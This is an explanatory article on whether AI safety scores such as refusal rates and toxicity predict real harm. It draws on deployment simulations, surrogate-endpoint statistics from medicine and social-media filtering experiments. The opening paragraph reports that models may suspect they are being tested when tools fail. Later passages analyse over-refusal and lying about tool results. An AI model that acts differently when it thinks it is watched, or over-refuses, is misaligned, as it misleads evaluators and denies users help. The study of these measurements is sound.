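In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggested that models often start to suspect they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations. If so, models may be especially likely to suspect a test in some of the most informative cases, because unexpected tool failures also tend to provoke misbehaviour.

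### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's main study, because the conversations it used are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations anonymously.

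The researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer models rewrite the final reply in each. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

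The forecasts were surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old. About two thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. But with five models in the analysis, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is close enough to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one in 100,000, but too rough to choose between two similar models.

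WildChat was least accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all kinds of misalignment, unless the two figures were averaged differently. Either way, the method looks better suited to ordinary chat.

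Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only slightly, from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97).

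The agreement suggests that the rankings are not just a quirk of one company's test. It doesn't show that either method predicts real rates, since the other companies' conversations are private too. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as fewer invented facts, rather than resistance to the serious dangers Petri was designed to find.

### What the forecasts leave out

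The private forecasts cover only some of the ways people use OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and all use through other companies' software. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations could include some of the most serious misuse.

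Replaying old conversations can't show how people will adapt to a new model. A user who gets a better answer may ask for something more ambitious, but the method simulates only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though these experiments compared models that differed only slightly.

OpenAI estimates that simulations can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Requests for help with biological weapons are probably rarer than this limit, so developers still need tests that target them directly.

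The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it missed half of the dangerous answers in each set, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 would appear as 10 both in the forecast and after release, and the forecast would seem perfect even though both figures were wrong. Since reasonable scorers disagree so widely, a second grader or a sample of human labels would make the comparison much more convincing.

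OpenAI was also studying its own models, with data that only it could see, though it published its failures as well as its successes. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that for the next check, OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed its simulation too much. Freezing a forecast is of little use unless the developer also keeps the means of checking it. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority.

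In the same card, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol and that disallowed mental-health replies would fall by about 40%. It compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, a sensible change because shared faults should partly cancel out. However, its threshold for a significant change was lenient (p < 0.1, with no correction for testing many categories). With ten categories and no real changes, about one could appear significant by chance.

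Even a perfect forecast would predict only how a grader rates a model's replies in real use, not whether those replies lead to harm. The simulation forecast 5.5 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the grader later found 3.7. The study did not track whether people who received the unsafe replies, or those who received safe ones, came to harm.

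## Testing whether gains in the score predict reductions in harm

To learn whether extra refusals protect anyone, researchers need records of both the score and the harm, and a way to judge whether changing the score changes the harm. They can get the wrong result if they only check whether people who get refusals come to less harm than people who get answers.

### How refusals and harm can rise together

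Suppose that 1,000 people each send a chatbot one request (all the numbers in this example are invented). Model A refuses 600 of the requests, and 2% of the people refused come to harm through displacement, meaning that they get worse help elsewhere. It answers the other 400, of which 200 are harmless and 200 are dangerous, and 20% of its answers to the dangerous requests lead to harm. Model B refuses the same 600 requests plus the 200 harmless ones, and 2% of those 200 people also come to harm through displacement. Model C refuses the same 600 plus the 200 dangerous ones.

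| Requests | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 that all three refuse | 12 harms | 12 harms | 12 harms |
| 200 dangerous | Answered, 40 harms | Answered, 40 harms | Refused, 4 harms |
| 200 harmless | Answered, 0 harms | Refused, 4 harms | Answered, 0 harms |
| **Refusal rate** | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| **Total harms** | 52 | 56 | 16 |

In the surrogate paradox, a change improves a score that is associated with less harm, yet harm increases. For example, replacing model A with model B could raise the refusal rate from 60% to 80% while increasing cases of harm from 52 to 56 among 1,000 users. Someone who looked only at model A's conversations would conclude that refusals protect people, because 2% of refused users came to harm, compared with 10% of those who got an answer.

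Model C has the same refusal rate as model B but cuts harm by more than two thirds. The 20-point gain therefore doesn't show whether harm fell, or by how much. A test of over-refusal would distinguish the two models, so developers have good reason to publish one.

### Prentice's criteria

The first formal attempt to define a valid surrogate came from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria. Let Z be the treatment (model A or model B), S the surrogate (refused or answered) and Y the outcome (harmed or unharmed), and let f stand for a probability distribution:

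$$\begin{aligned}
f(S \mid Z) &\neq f(S) && \text{the treatment changes the surrogate} \\
f(Y \mid Z) &\neq f(Y) && \text{the treatment changes the outcome} \\
f(Y \mid S) &\neq f(Y) && \text{the surrogate is associated with the outcome} \\
f(Y \mid S, Z) &= f(Y \mid S) && \text{the surrogate captures the whole effect}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line means that, once you know whether a request was refused, the risk of harm doesn't depend on which model handled it. Refusals fail this criterion in the example because, among people who got an answer, 10% came to harm with model A and 20% with model B.

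The criterion is good at rejecting bad surrogates but can't prove that a surrogate is good. To reject one, researchers look for a statistically significant effect of the treatment that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If they find none, the surrogate may capture the whole effect, or the study may have been too small to detect the rest. With 1,000 requests per model, the gap between harm rates of 10% and 20% among answered requests would be highly significant. With 100 requests per model and the same proportions, there would be 4 harms among 40 answers and 4 among 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. The refusal rate would then seem to pass. The smaller the study, the more likely this error is.

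The requirement that the treatment change the outcome is also hard to verify. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52 and 56 harms per 1,000 would require about 50,000 requests per model.

MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, also note that few real surrogates capture a treatment's entire effect, so the standard is probably unrealistic. They add that the four criteria match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive, and that the criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, someone in a crisis may be more likely both to send requests that a model refuses and to come to harm whatever it replies. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this last limitation at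 more length.

### The proportion of the effect explained

An obvious improvement is to ask how much of the effect the surrogate captures instead of demanding all of it. Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 1992:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is 1 if no effect remains and 0 if adjusting makes no difference.

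The proportion explained can be negative or exceed 100%. Model B raises the risk of harm by 0.4 percentage points compared with model A. A linear regression that adjusts for refusals gives an effect of 2.8 points, seven times as large, so the proportion explained is 1 − 7, or −600%. It exceeds 100% if the adjustment reverses the direction of the effect.

The measure is also imprecise. MacCormick and colleagues report that its confidence interval is wide unless the treatment's effect on the outcome is more than four times the effect's standard error. In the example, the effect is only about 0.4 times its standard error. Reaching four would take roughly 100,000 requests per model, and a researcher with such strong evidence about harm would have less need of a surrogate.

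### Sorting requests by what both models would do

Adjusting for refusals gave the wrong result because the people who got answers from model A were not comparable with those who got answers from model B. Half of model A's answers were to harmless requests, while all of model B's were to dangerous ones. The two models' answers to dangerous requests were equally bad.

Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification in 2002 to get around this problem. The method sorts patients by the values the surrogate would take under both treatments (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). For the chatbots, it sorts the requests into three groups, with 600 that both models refuse, 200 that both answer, and 200 that only model B refuses. Comparing harm within a group is fair because the group contains the same requests whichever model people use.

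Frangakis and Rubin set two requirements for a surrogate. The first, causal necessity, is that the treatment affects the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. Refusals satisfy this in the example, since the two models cause the same harm on the 800 requests they treat alike, but harm still rises overall. The second is that the surrogate predicts the outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate. Refusals fail this requirement because models B and C have the same refusal rate but very different results.

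In a drug trial, researchers can't observe how a patient would respond to each treatment, because nobody takes both at once, so they have to rely on assumptions to group patients by those responses. AI researchers can send the same request to both models, several times if the replies vary, and see how each responds. They still can't see what would have happened to the same person after the other model's reply.

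Gilbert and Hudgens developed this approach in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*. It measures how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. In the example, changing an answer to a refusal lowers the risk by 18 percentage points for a dangerous request and raises it by 2 points for a harmless one. An average of these effects would mislead anyone who didn't know which requests the next model would start to refuse.

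### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Passing these tests is not enough to exclude the surrogate paradox, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, which cites the heart drugs tested in CAST as a notable case. There are stricter conditions that do exclude it. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three, from work by Parast and colleagues. Suppose that higher values of both S and Y are better, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mark the new treatment and the old one:

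$$\begin{aligned}
&P(Y^a > y \mid S^a = s) \text{ increases with } s, \text{ for } a = 0, 1 \\
&P(S^1 > s) \geq P(S^0 > s) \text{ for every } s \\
&P(Y^1 > y \mid S^1 = s) \geq P(Y^0 > y \mid S^0 = s) \text{ for every } s
\end{aligned}$$

A new treatment is guaranteed to be no worse overall than the old one if better values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, the new treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, and people with the same value of the surrogate do at least as well on the new treatment as on the old one. The new treatment then moves people towards values of the surrogate that go with better outcomes, without making the outcome worse at any value.

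Model B meets two of the conditions, because refused users do better than answered ones and model B refuses more often than model A. It fails the last condition because, among users who got an answer, 90% were unharmed with model A and only 80% with model B.

The condition about the whole range matters for toxicity scores. A filter could lower a chatbot's average toxicity score from 0.20 to 0.15 by making mildly rude text politer, while also doubling the number of messages that score above 0.9. If only those messages cause distress, distress would double even though the average score improved.

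Researchers can check all three conditions in a randomised trial that records the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also offers criteria that depend only on observed data. But a company that wants to use a surrogate for a new model has no outcome data for that model yet, so it has to assume that what held for earlier models still holds.

When data are lacking, MacCormick and colleagues recommend three questions from the epidemiologist VanderWeele. Adapted to a stricter model, they are:

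- Might the model harm people in some way that has nothing to do with refusals, such as giving worse medical advice?
- Might refusals go with less harm only because the people who get them differ from those who get answers?
- Might the model refuse more requests from people whom a refusal doesn't protect?

If the answer to all of these questions is "probably not", the surrogate is less likely to mislead. For a typical new release, it would be hard to give that answer to any of them. A new model usually differs from the old one in much more than its refusals, and over-refusal is common enough that developers routinely test for it. A "yes" doesn't prove the surrogate is wrong, though, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

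### From individuals to trials

Most of the methods so far use data from one trial. In 1998, Buyse and Molenberghs proposed measuring two associations separately, and by 2000 statisticians had extended the approach to collections of trials. It has since become a standard method in cancer research.

The individual-level association measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among people under the same treatment. The trial-level association measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials. Researchers often express each as an R², which runs from 0 (no help in predicting) to 1 (perfect prediction). A company that wants to know whether a stricter model will reduce harm needs the trial-level association.

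A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare yet be almost useless for predicting how well a treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who took drugs before surgery. Patients left with no detectable invasive cancer, called a pathological complete response, relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But knowing how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses was almost no help in predicting how much it would delay relapse or death (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

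By contrast, disease-free survival was a good surrogate for overall survival in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the cancer cells have too much of the growth protein HER2. The trial-level R² was 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict well for individuals but badly for trials. First, a treatment may affect survival by another route, such as a toxic side effect. Second, healthier patients may do better on both the surrogate and survival, whatever the drug does. Third, doctors may respond to the surrogate by giving more aggressive treatment to patients whose tumours remain. This can improve those patients' survival enough that a drug with fewer complete responses has the same overall survival.

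Something similar could happen on a chatbot platform where staff review the accounts of users whose requests the model refuses. The amount of harm would then depend on the staff as well as the model, so a cut in staffing could change the relationship between refusals and harm.

A strong trial-level association can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time patients lived without their disease getting worse predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that such associations may weaken as more treatments become available after the disease progresses. The association between refusals and reduced harm may weaken in a similar way, since a refusal from one model probably prevents less harm when users have more alternatives.

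### A worked example with eight releases

To estimate the trial-level association, researchers first calculate two numbers for each trial: the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the outcome (β). They then fit a line through the pairs:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here i is the trial, the γs are the line's intercept and slope, and ε is the part of the effect on the outcome that the surrogate doesn't predict. Ideally, the slope is nonzero and the intercept is zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate is predicted to have no effect on the outcome.

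Suppose that a company tested eight new releases, each against the model it replaced, by randomly assigning users to one or the other. The results are invented:

| Release | Gain in safety score (points) | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | −2% (harm rose) |
| 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 6% |
| 6 | 12 | 2% |
| 7 | 14 | 8% |
| 8 | 16 | 4% |

The average gain is 9 points and the average fall in harm is 3%. The squared distances from these averages add up to 168 for the score and 70 for harm, and the products of the paired distances also add up to 70. That gives:

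$$\text{slope} = \frac{70}{168} = 0.42 \qquad R^2 = \frac{70^2}{168 \times 70} = 0.42$$

The slope and the R² are both 0.42 by coincidence. The slope means each extra point on the score is associated with a further 0.42 percentage point reduction in harm, while the R² means the score accounts for 42% of the variation in harm reduction between releases.

Seven of the eight releases reduced harm, and larger gains tended to go with larger reductions, so a company might feel entitled to rely on the score. But it wants to predict the effect of the ninth release, and eight points scattered this widely give a very uncertain prediction. The lower 95% prediction limit for a score gain of x is:

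$$L(x) = -0.75 + 0.417x - 6.38\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{(x - 9)^2}{168}}$$

For a gain of 16 points, the line predicts a 5.9% fall in harm, but the limits range from a 1.7% rise to a 13.5% fall. Larger gains do little to rule out a rise, because the prediction becomes less certain the further it goes beyond the data. The largest rise within the limits shrinks to about 0.6% for a gain of 31 points, then grows again.

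The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest gain in the surrogate at which the lower limit of the predicted benefit reaches zero, so that some benefit can be predicted with the stated confidence. Here the lower limit stays below zero for every gain, so there is no surrogate threshold effect. However much the score improved, the company could not rule out that the new release increased harm.

With 80 releases scattered in the same pattern, R² would still be 0.42, but there would be a surrogate threshold effect of about 13 points. The threshold therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as the strength of the association. A real analysis would also have to allow for error in each release's measured effects, which this one treats as exact.

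### What health agencies accept

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has set numerical standards for the trial-level association. Weir and Taylor report that IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the correlation is at least 0.85 (R² of at least 0.72), and moderately reliable if it is between 0.7 and 0.85 (R² between 0.49 and 0.72). The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to meet the standard, which makes it much stricter than if only the estimated correlation had to.

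Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, for instance, has an R² of 0.85, but its interval starts at 0.67, so it would rate as moderately reliable. The early colorectal result, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.00, would pass comfortably, but the later one falls well short because its interval starts at 0.24. For the eight invented releases, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.86, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

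Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 73 health technology assessment agencies, which found that only 29 had guidance that mentioned surrogates and only IQWiG discussed acceptable cut-offs. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence instead asks companies to quantify the uncertainty in the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome, and to carry it through to their estimates of benefit.

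Statisticians also dispute whether a cut-off for R² makes sense. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) summarises two objections from Gail and colleagues. The first is that an R² of 1 is unattainable in practice, and nobody can say what lower value is good enough. The second is that if R² is below 1, some uncertainty about a new treatment's effect on the outcome will remain however many people take part in its trial, whereas if the outcome is measured directly, a bigger trial always gives a more precise answer. The surrogate threshold effect partly addresses the first objection, because doctors can judge whether a drug is likely to achieve an effect of that size.

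Regulators often accept much weaker evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration approved cancer drugs based on surrogates 194 times between 1992 and 2019. A review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of these approvals, and the correlation was consistently high for only 5%. The agency also accepts pathological complete response for provisional approval of breast cancer drugs, despite the R² of 0.03, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

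Caution about surrogates seems justified. Weir and Taylor describe a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials that used surrogates, 62% reported a benefit, compared with 37% of those that measured outcomes patients care about. The estimated effects were also 28% to 48% larger in the trials that used surrogates.

### What could count as a trial of a safeguard

An AI company could use several methods to produce the pairs of effects this analysis needs. In a randomised rollout, it gives a new model to some users and keeps the rest on the old one for a few months. It could also keep the model the same and switch a single safeguard, such as a filter, on or off for randomly chosen accounts. This isolates the safeguard's effect, whereas a new model changes many things at once. If withholding an established safeguard would be unethical, the company could randomise the order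 in which users receive a new one.

Staggered launches are a weaker alternative. If a safeguard launches in some countries before others, researchers can compare the change in harm in the early countries with the change in those still waiting. They have to assume that harm would have followed the same trend in both groups without the safeguard. An advantage is that national or regional figures can include victims who never used the chatbot, at least when they live in the same place as the person who harmed them.

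Comparing successive releases without randomization is much less reliable. Between releases, a company may gain users, add tools, change its other safeguards and attract news coverage that prompts people to report problems. If the number of users doubles while the risk per user falls by a quarter, the number of harms rises by half. Scores also tend to improve over time, so anything else that changes steadily over the same period will seem related to them. The eight invented releases avoided this problem only because the company compared each one with its predecessor at the same time, on randomly assigned users.

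A company might be able to start with one large experiment instead of dozens of separate ones. Weir and Taylor note that researchers can treat the sites of one large trial as if they were small trials. A rollout in 40 countries could therefore provide 40 pairs of effects on the score and on harm. But all 40 would concern the same model, and validation may not carry over to a different type of safeguard, just as it may not carry over to a different class of drug.

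Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Even a single trial measuring overdoses would need about 1.5 million users in each group, and this method needs many trials, so it makes sense to begin with harms that are common and appear quickly, such as distress after abusive messages.

Smaller studies can still contribute. In their guidance, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to consider recording the true outcome even when a trial is too small to give a clear result for it. Others can later pool the data to validate the surrogate, and the data may also reveal unexpected harm.

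For very rare failures, even the effect on the score is hard to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result on 458 independent prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. But if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A safeguard could therefore halve the rate of the rarest failures without visibly changing the score, leaving the regression without a measurable score change to use as its predictor.

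### Lessons from simulated participants

Researchers at Spotify have applied surrogate theory to a different use of language models, predicting how people would react in an A/B test. In these tests, companies randomly show visitors one of two versions of a page and compare what they do. Some companies now want to use a language model's predictions instead. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats the model's prediction as a surrogate for what people do and works out when it gives the right answer.

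They start by fitting a calibration function to past experiments on people. This function converts the prediction S, together with background information X, into an expected human outcome Y. For the result to be correct in a new experiment without people, two assumptions have to hold:

$$Y \perp Z \mid X, S \qquad\qquad Y \perp P \mid X, S$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption on the left is surrogacy, Prentice's requirement that the surrogate capture the treatment's whole effect. The assumption on the right is comparability, which requires the same prediction to correspond to the same human behaviour in the human and simulated experiments. P marks which of the two experiments the data come from.

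Persson and colleagues tested the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of A/B tests between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of the tests they used, one headline was phrased as a question and the other was not. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times, and averaged the predictions. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate slightly:

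| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Uncalibrated predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two rows use flexible machine-learning methods for the calibration. Persson and colleagues write that these close the gap, by which they mean the remaining difference from the human effect was not statistically significant. But the estimates were still about a third too small, and as with Prentice's criteria, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one.

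Several of their ideas could apply to safety scores, with a grader's score in place of the prediction and harm to users in place of the clicks. Surrogacy would then mean that two replies with the same score carry the same risk for similar users, whichever model wrote them. This could easily be false, since a curt refusal and a sympathetic one that gives a helpline number may well get the same score.

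Their test for detecting such failures would also be useful. Researchers would fit the calibration on some conversations from a past trial, use it to predict harm in the rest, and compare the average prediction with the actual rate for each model. A clear mismatch would show that the score misses something, though the score could still fail for the next safeguard even if the two rates matched.

Averaging scores over several replies to each request also helps. If random variation between replies is as large as the real variation the score is meant to detect, calibrating on one reply per request recovers half of the true effect under the paper's linear model, while averaging ten replies recovers 91%.

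Other parts of the method transfer less well. Upworthy recorded every click immediately, whereas a chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a user, so it has little to calibrate against. Even for clicks, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* warns that a calibration may not be valid six months later, and that nobody can verify the assumptions for a treatment unlike any tested before. Headlines were close to an ideal case because language models learn from huge amounts of text about what makes people click. For long-term outcomes, clicks must themselves serve as a surrogate for whatever the company ultimately wants. Safety scores have the same difficulty, since a score has to predict what people do with a reply, and what they do has to predict injury.

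### The missing dataset

No public dataset appears to pair changes in AI safety scores with changes in harm across models or safeguards. Without such a dataset, nobody can calculate a trial-level R² or a surrogate threshold effect for refusal rates. Yu and colleagues write that the relationship between toxicity scores and real-world outcomes "remains unknown". They mention one notable exception to the general lack of calibration, the MEDFAIR benchmark, which links measures of fairness to established measures of clinical performance.

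The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence for surrogates. The lowest level is a plausible mechanism, the next is an association in observational studies, and the highest is randomised trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. For most harms, refusal rates are still supported only by a plausible mechanism. Toxicity has somewhat better evidence, because researchers have run experiments that reduced people's exposure to toxic text.

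## Toxicity scores: evidence from experiments and laws that reduced exposure

The best evidence on whether less toxicity leaves people better off comes from studies of social media posts written by people. Chatbot replies differ from these posts in important ways, and nobody appears to have run similar experiments on them. But the social media studies measured toxicity with the kind of classifier that developers use to grade language models, and they also recorded what happened to people. In one experiment, readers whose feeds became less toxic wrote less toxic posts, but in another, readers with less toxic feeds reported more anxiety and depression. A German law that made platforms delete hateful posts may have slightly reduced attacks on refugees.

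### Hiding toxic posts from readers

For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues recruited Americans who use social media on desktop computers and asked them to install a browser extension. The advertisements offered a paid opportunity to improve their social media experience and didn't mention toxicity. For the treatment group, the extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit that scored above 0.33 on Perspective API, and the posts below usually moved up to fill the gap. Jigsaw's retraining can shift Perspective's scores, but random assignment spreads any shift evenly across the groups.

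The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to filtering. Half of these also had a second classifier to detect language that treats an opposing group as inferior or less than human. Another 20% had nothing hidden. For the remaining 20%, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random. This served as a placebo, because random hiding would also upset people if missing posts alone were enough to upset them.

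Participants filled in two standard questionnaires, GAD-7 for anxiety and PHQ-8 for depression, at the start and again after six weeks. They reported how often they had had symptoms such as trouble sleeping or relaxing in the past two weeks. These answers describe how people feel, so they are much closer to a harm outcome than a toxicity score is.

The filter did its job almost perfectly. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treatment groups saw. The platforms kept supplying similar shares of toxic content to both, so their algorithms apparently didn't compensate. However, the treatment groups' symptoms got worse relative to the control groups'. These are the results for the 664 people in the main analysis, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

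| Measure | Effect of filtering | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combined symptoms, in standard deviations | +0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Anxiety, on a scale of 0 to 21 | +0.74 | 0.19 to 1.30 |
| Depression, on a scale of 0 to 24 | +0.88 | 0.28 to 1.49 |
| People with at least moderate symptoms, in percentage points | +12.1 | 5.2 to 19.0 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is small. For the sort of people who took part, the interval rules out any average benefit and any average harm larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with this precision has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

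The size of the 12.1-percentage-point rise, which looks more alarming than the other results, depends on the cut-off. The researchers rescaled the depression questionnaire to match a longer version, which in practice lowered the cut-off from 10 points to 9. With a cut-off of 10, the rise is 9.3 percentage points (2.6 to 16.0). Neither analysis was in the plan they registered before the experiment.

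Filtering toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.20 standard deviations compared with hiding posts at random. Random hiding had no significant effect compared with no hiding (−0.08, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.08), which suggests that losing toxic posts in particular made people feel worse. Together, the two figures imply that filtering raised symptoms by about 0.12 compared with an untouched feed, the comparison that matters most to a platform deciding whether to filter.

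### How much to trust the result

There are good reasons to take this result seriously. Mental health was the registered main outcome, and the registered analysis gives a similar estimate (0.14) for all 699 people who completed the six-week survey. The effect was similar in both waves of the experiment, during the 2024 US election campaign and in mid-2025. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, helped fund the study and had no obvious reason to want this result.

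But the study enrolled 1,394 participants, fewer than the roughly 2,578 planned, and half of those enrolled completed the survey. Dropout was about equal in the treatment and control groups, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The effect is also surprisingly large for such a modest change. In earlier experiments that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, people who left Facebook entirely before US elections felt better by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Taken at face value, hiding about 8% of a desktop feed made people feel worse by roughly twice that amount. The true effect may well be smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, though chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it (p = 0.003).

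The researchers favour loneliness as the explanation. It rose by 0.34 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.56). Readers also learn from a friend's angry post what the friend is doing and cares about, and the filter removes that information along with the anger. In support of this, the harm was greater among people who saw more posts from peers, as opposed to public figures and pages. It was close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and often don't know each other. Much of the hidden political content also came from the reader's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the participant's party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear.

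The evidence on loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It comes from 171 people in the second wave, because the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave had shown unexpected harm, and they mistakenly left out one of the three standard questions. First-wave participants answered the loneliness questions only at 12 weeks, when the groups differed by just 0.07 standard deviations.

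The filter hid about 99% of toxic content, but the people it was supposed to help felt slightly worse. A company that tracked only toxicity would have considered the filter a great success. Whatever the mechanism, the result resembles the torcetrapib trial, in which a drug greatly improved cholesterol levels but more patients died.

The experiment didn't measure the effect on the targets of abuse. If the extension hides an insult from one reader, the person insulted can still see it. Deleting the insult for everyone might help that person a great deal, even if other readers felt lonelier. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating, but suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to look, or moderating posts from peers more lightly than posts from public figures.

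### What readers did when their feeds changed

An earlier experiment, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), examined how people respond to a less toxic feed. It recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. A browser extension recorded their normal activity for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them for the next six. It identified toxic text mainly with Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, using a threshold of 0.3. The extension hid 6.6% of content, and the average toxicity score of what people saw fell by 73%.

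People with the filter spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and 6.8% less on YouTube, while time on Twitter didn't change significantly. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the filter didn't change what they wrote. Toxicity therefore seems to spread somewhat from what people read to what they write, so a filter could benefit people who don't have it. But this finding links one toxicity score to another, and the experiment didn't track whether the less toxic posts hurt anyone less.

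Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 sites that the extension didn't filter, mostly social media such as Reddit. The estimated reductions on the three filtered platforms add up to about 2.3 minutes, so roughly four fifths of the lost time moved to these sites, though these estimates are imprecise. The later mental-health paper reports that people did not move towards more toxic sites. Even so, logs from the filtered platforms alone would overstate how much less toxicity people saw.

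A survey at the end of the experiment found no significant effect on well-being. Only 384 people in the main sample answered it, and the researchers warn against treating the result as definitive. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the later finding on anxiety and depression.

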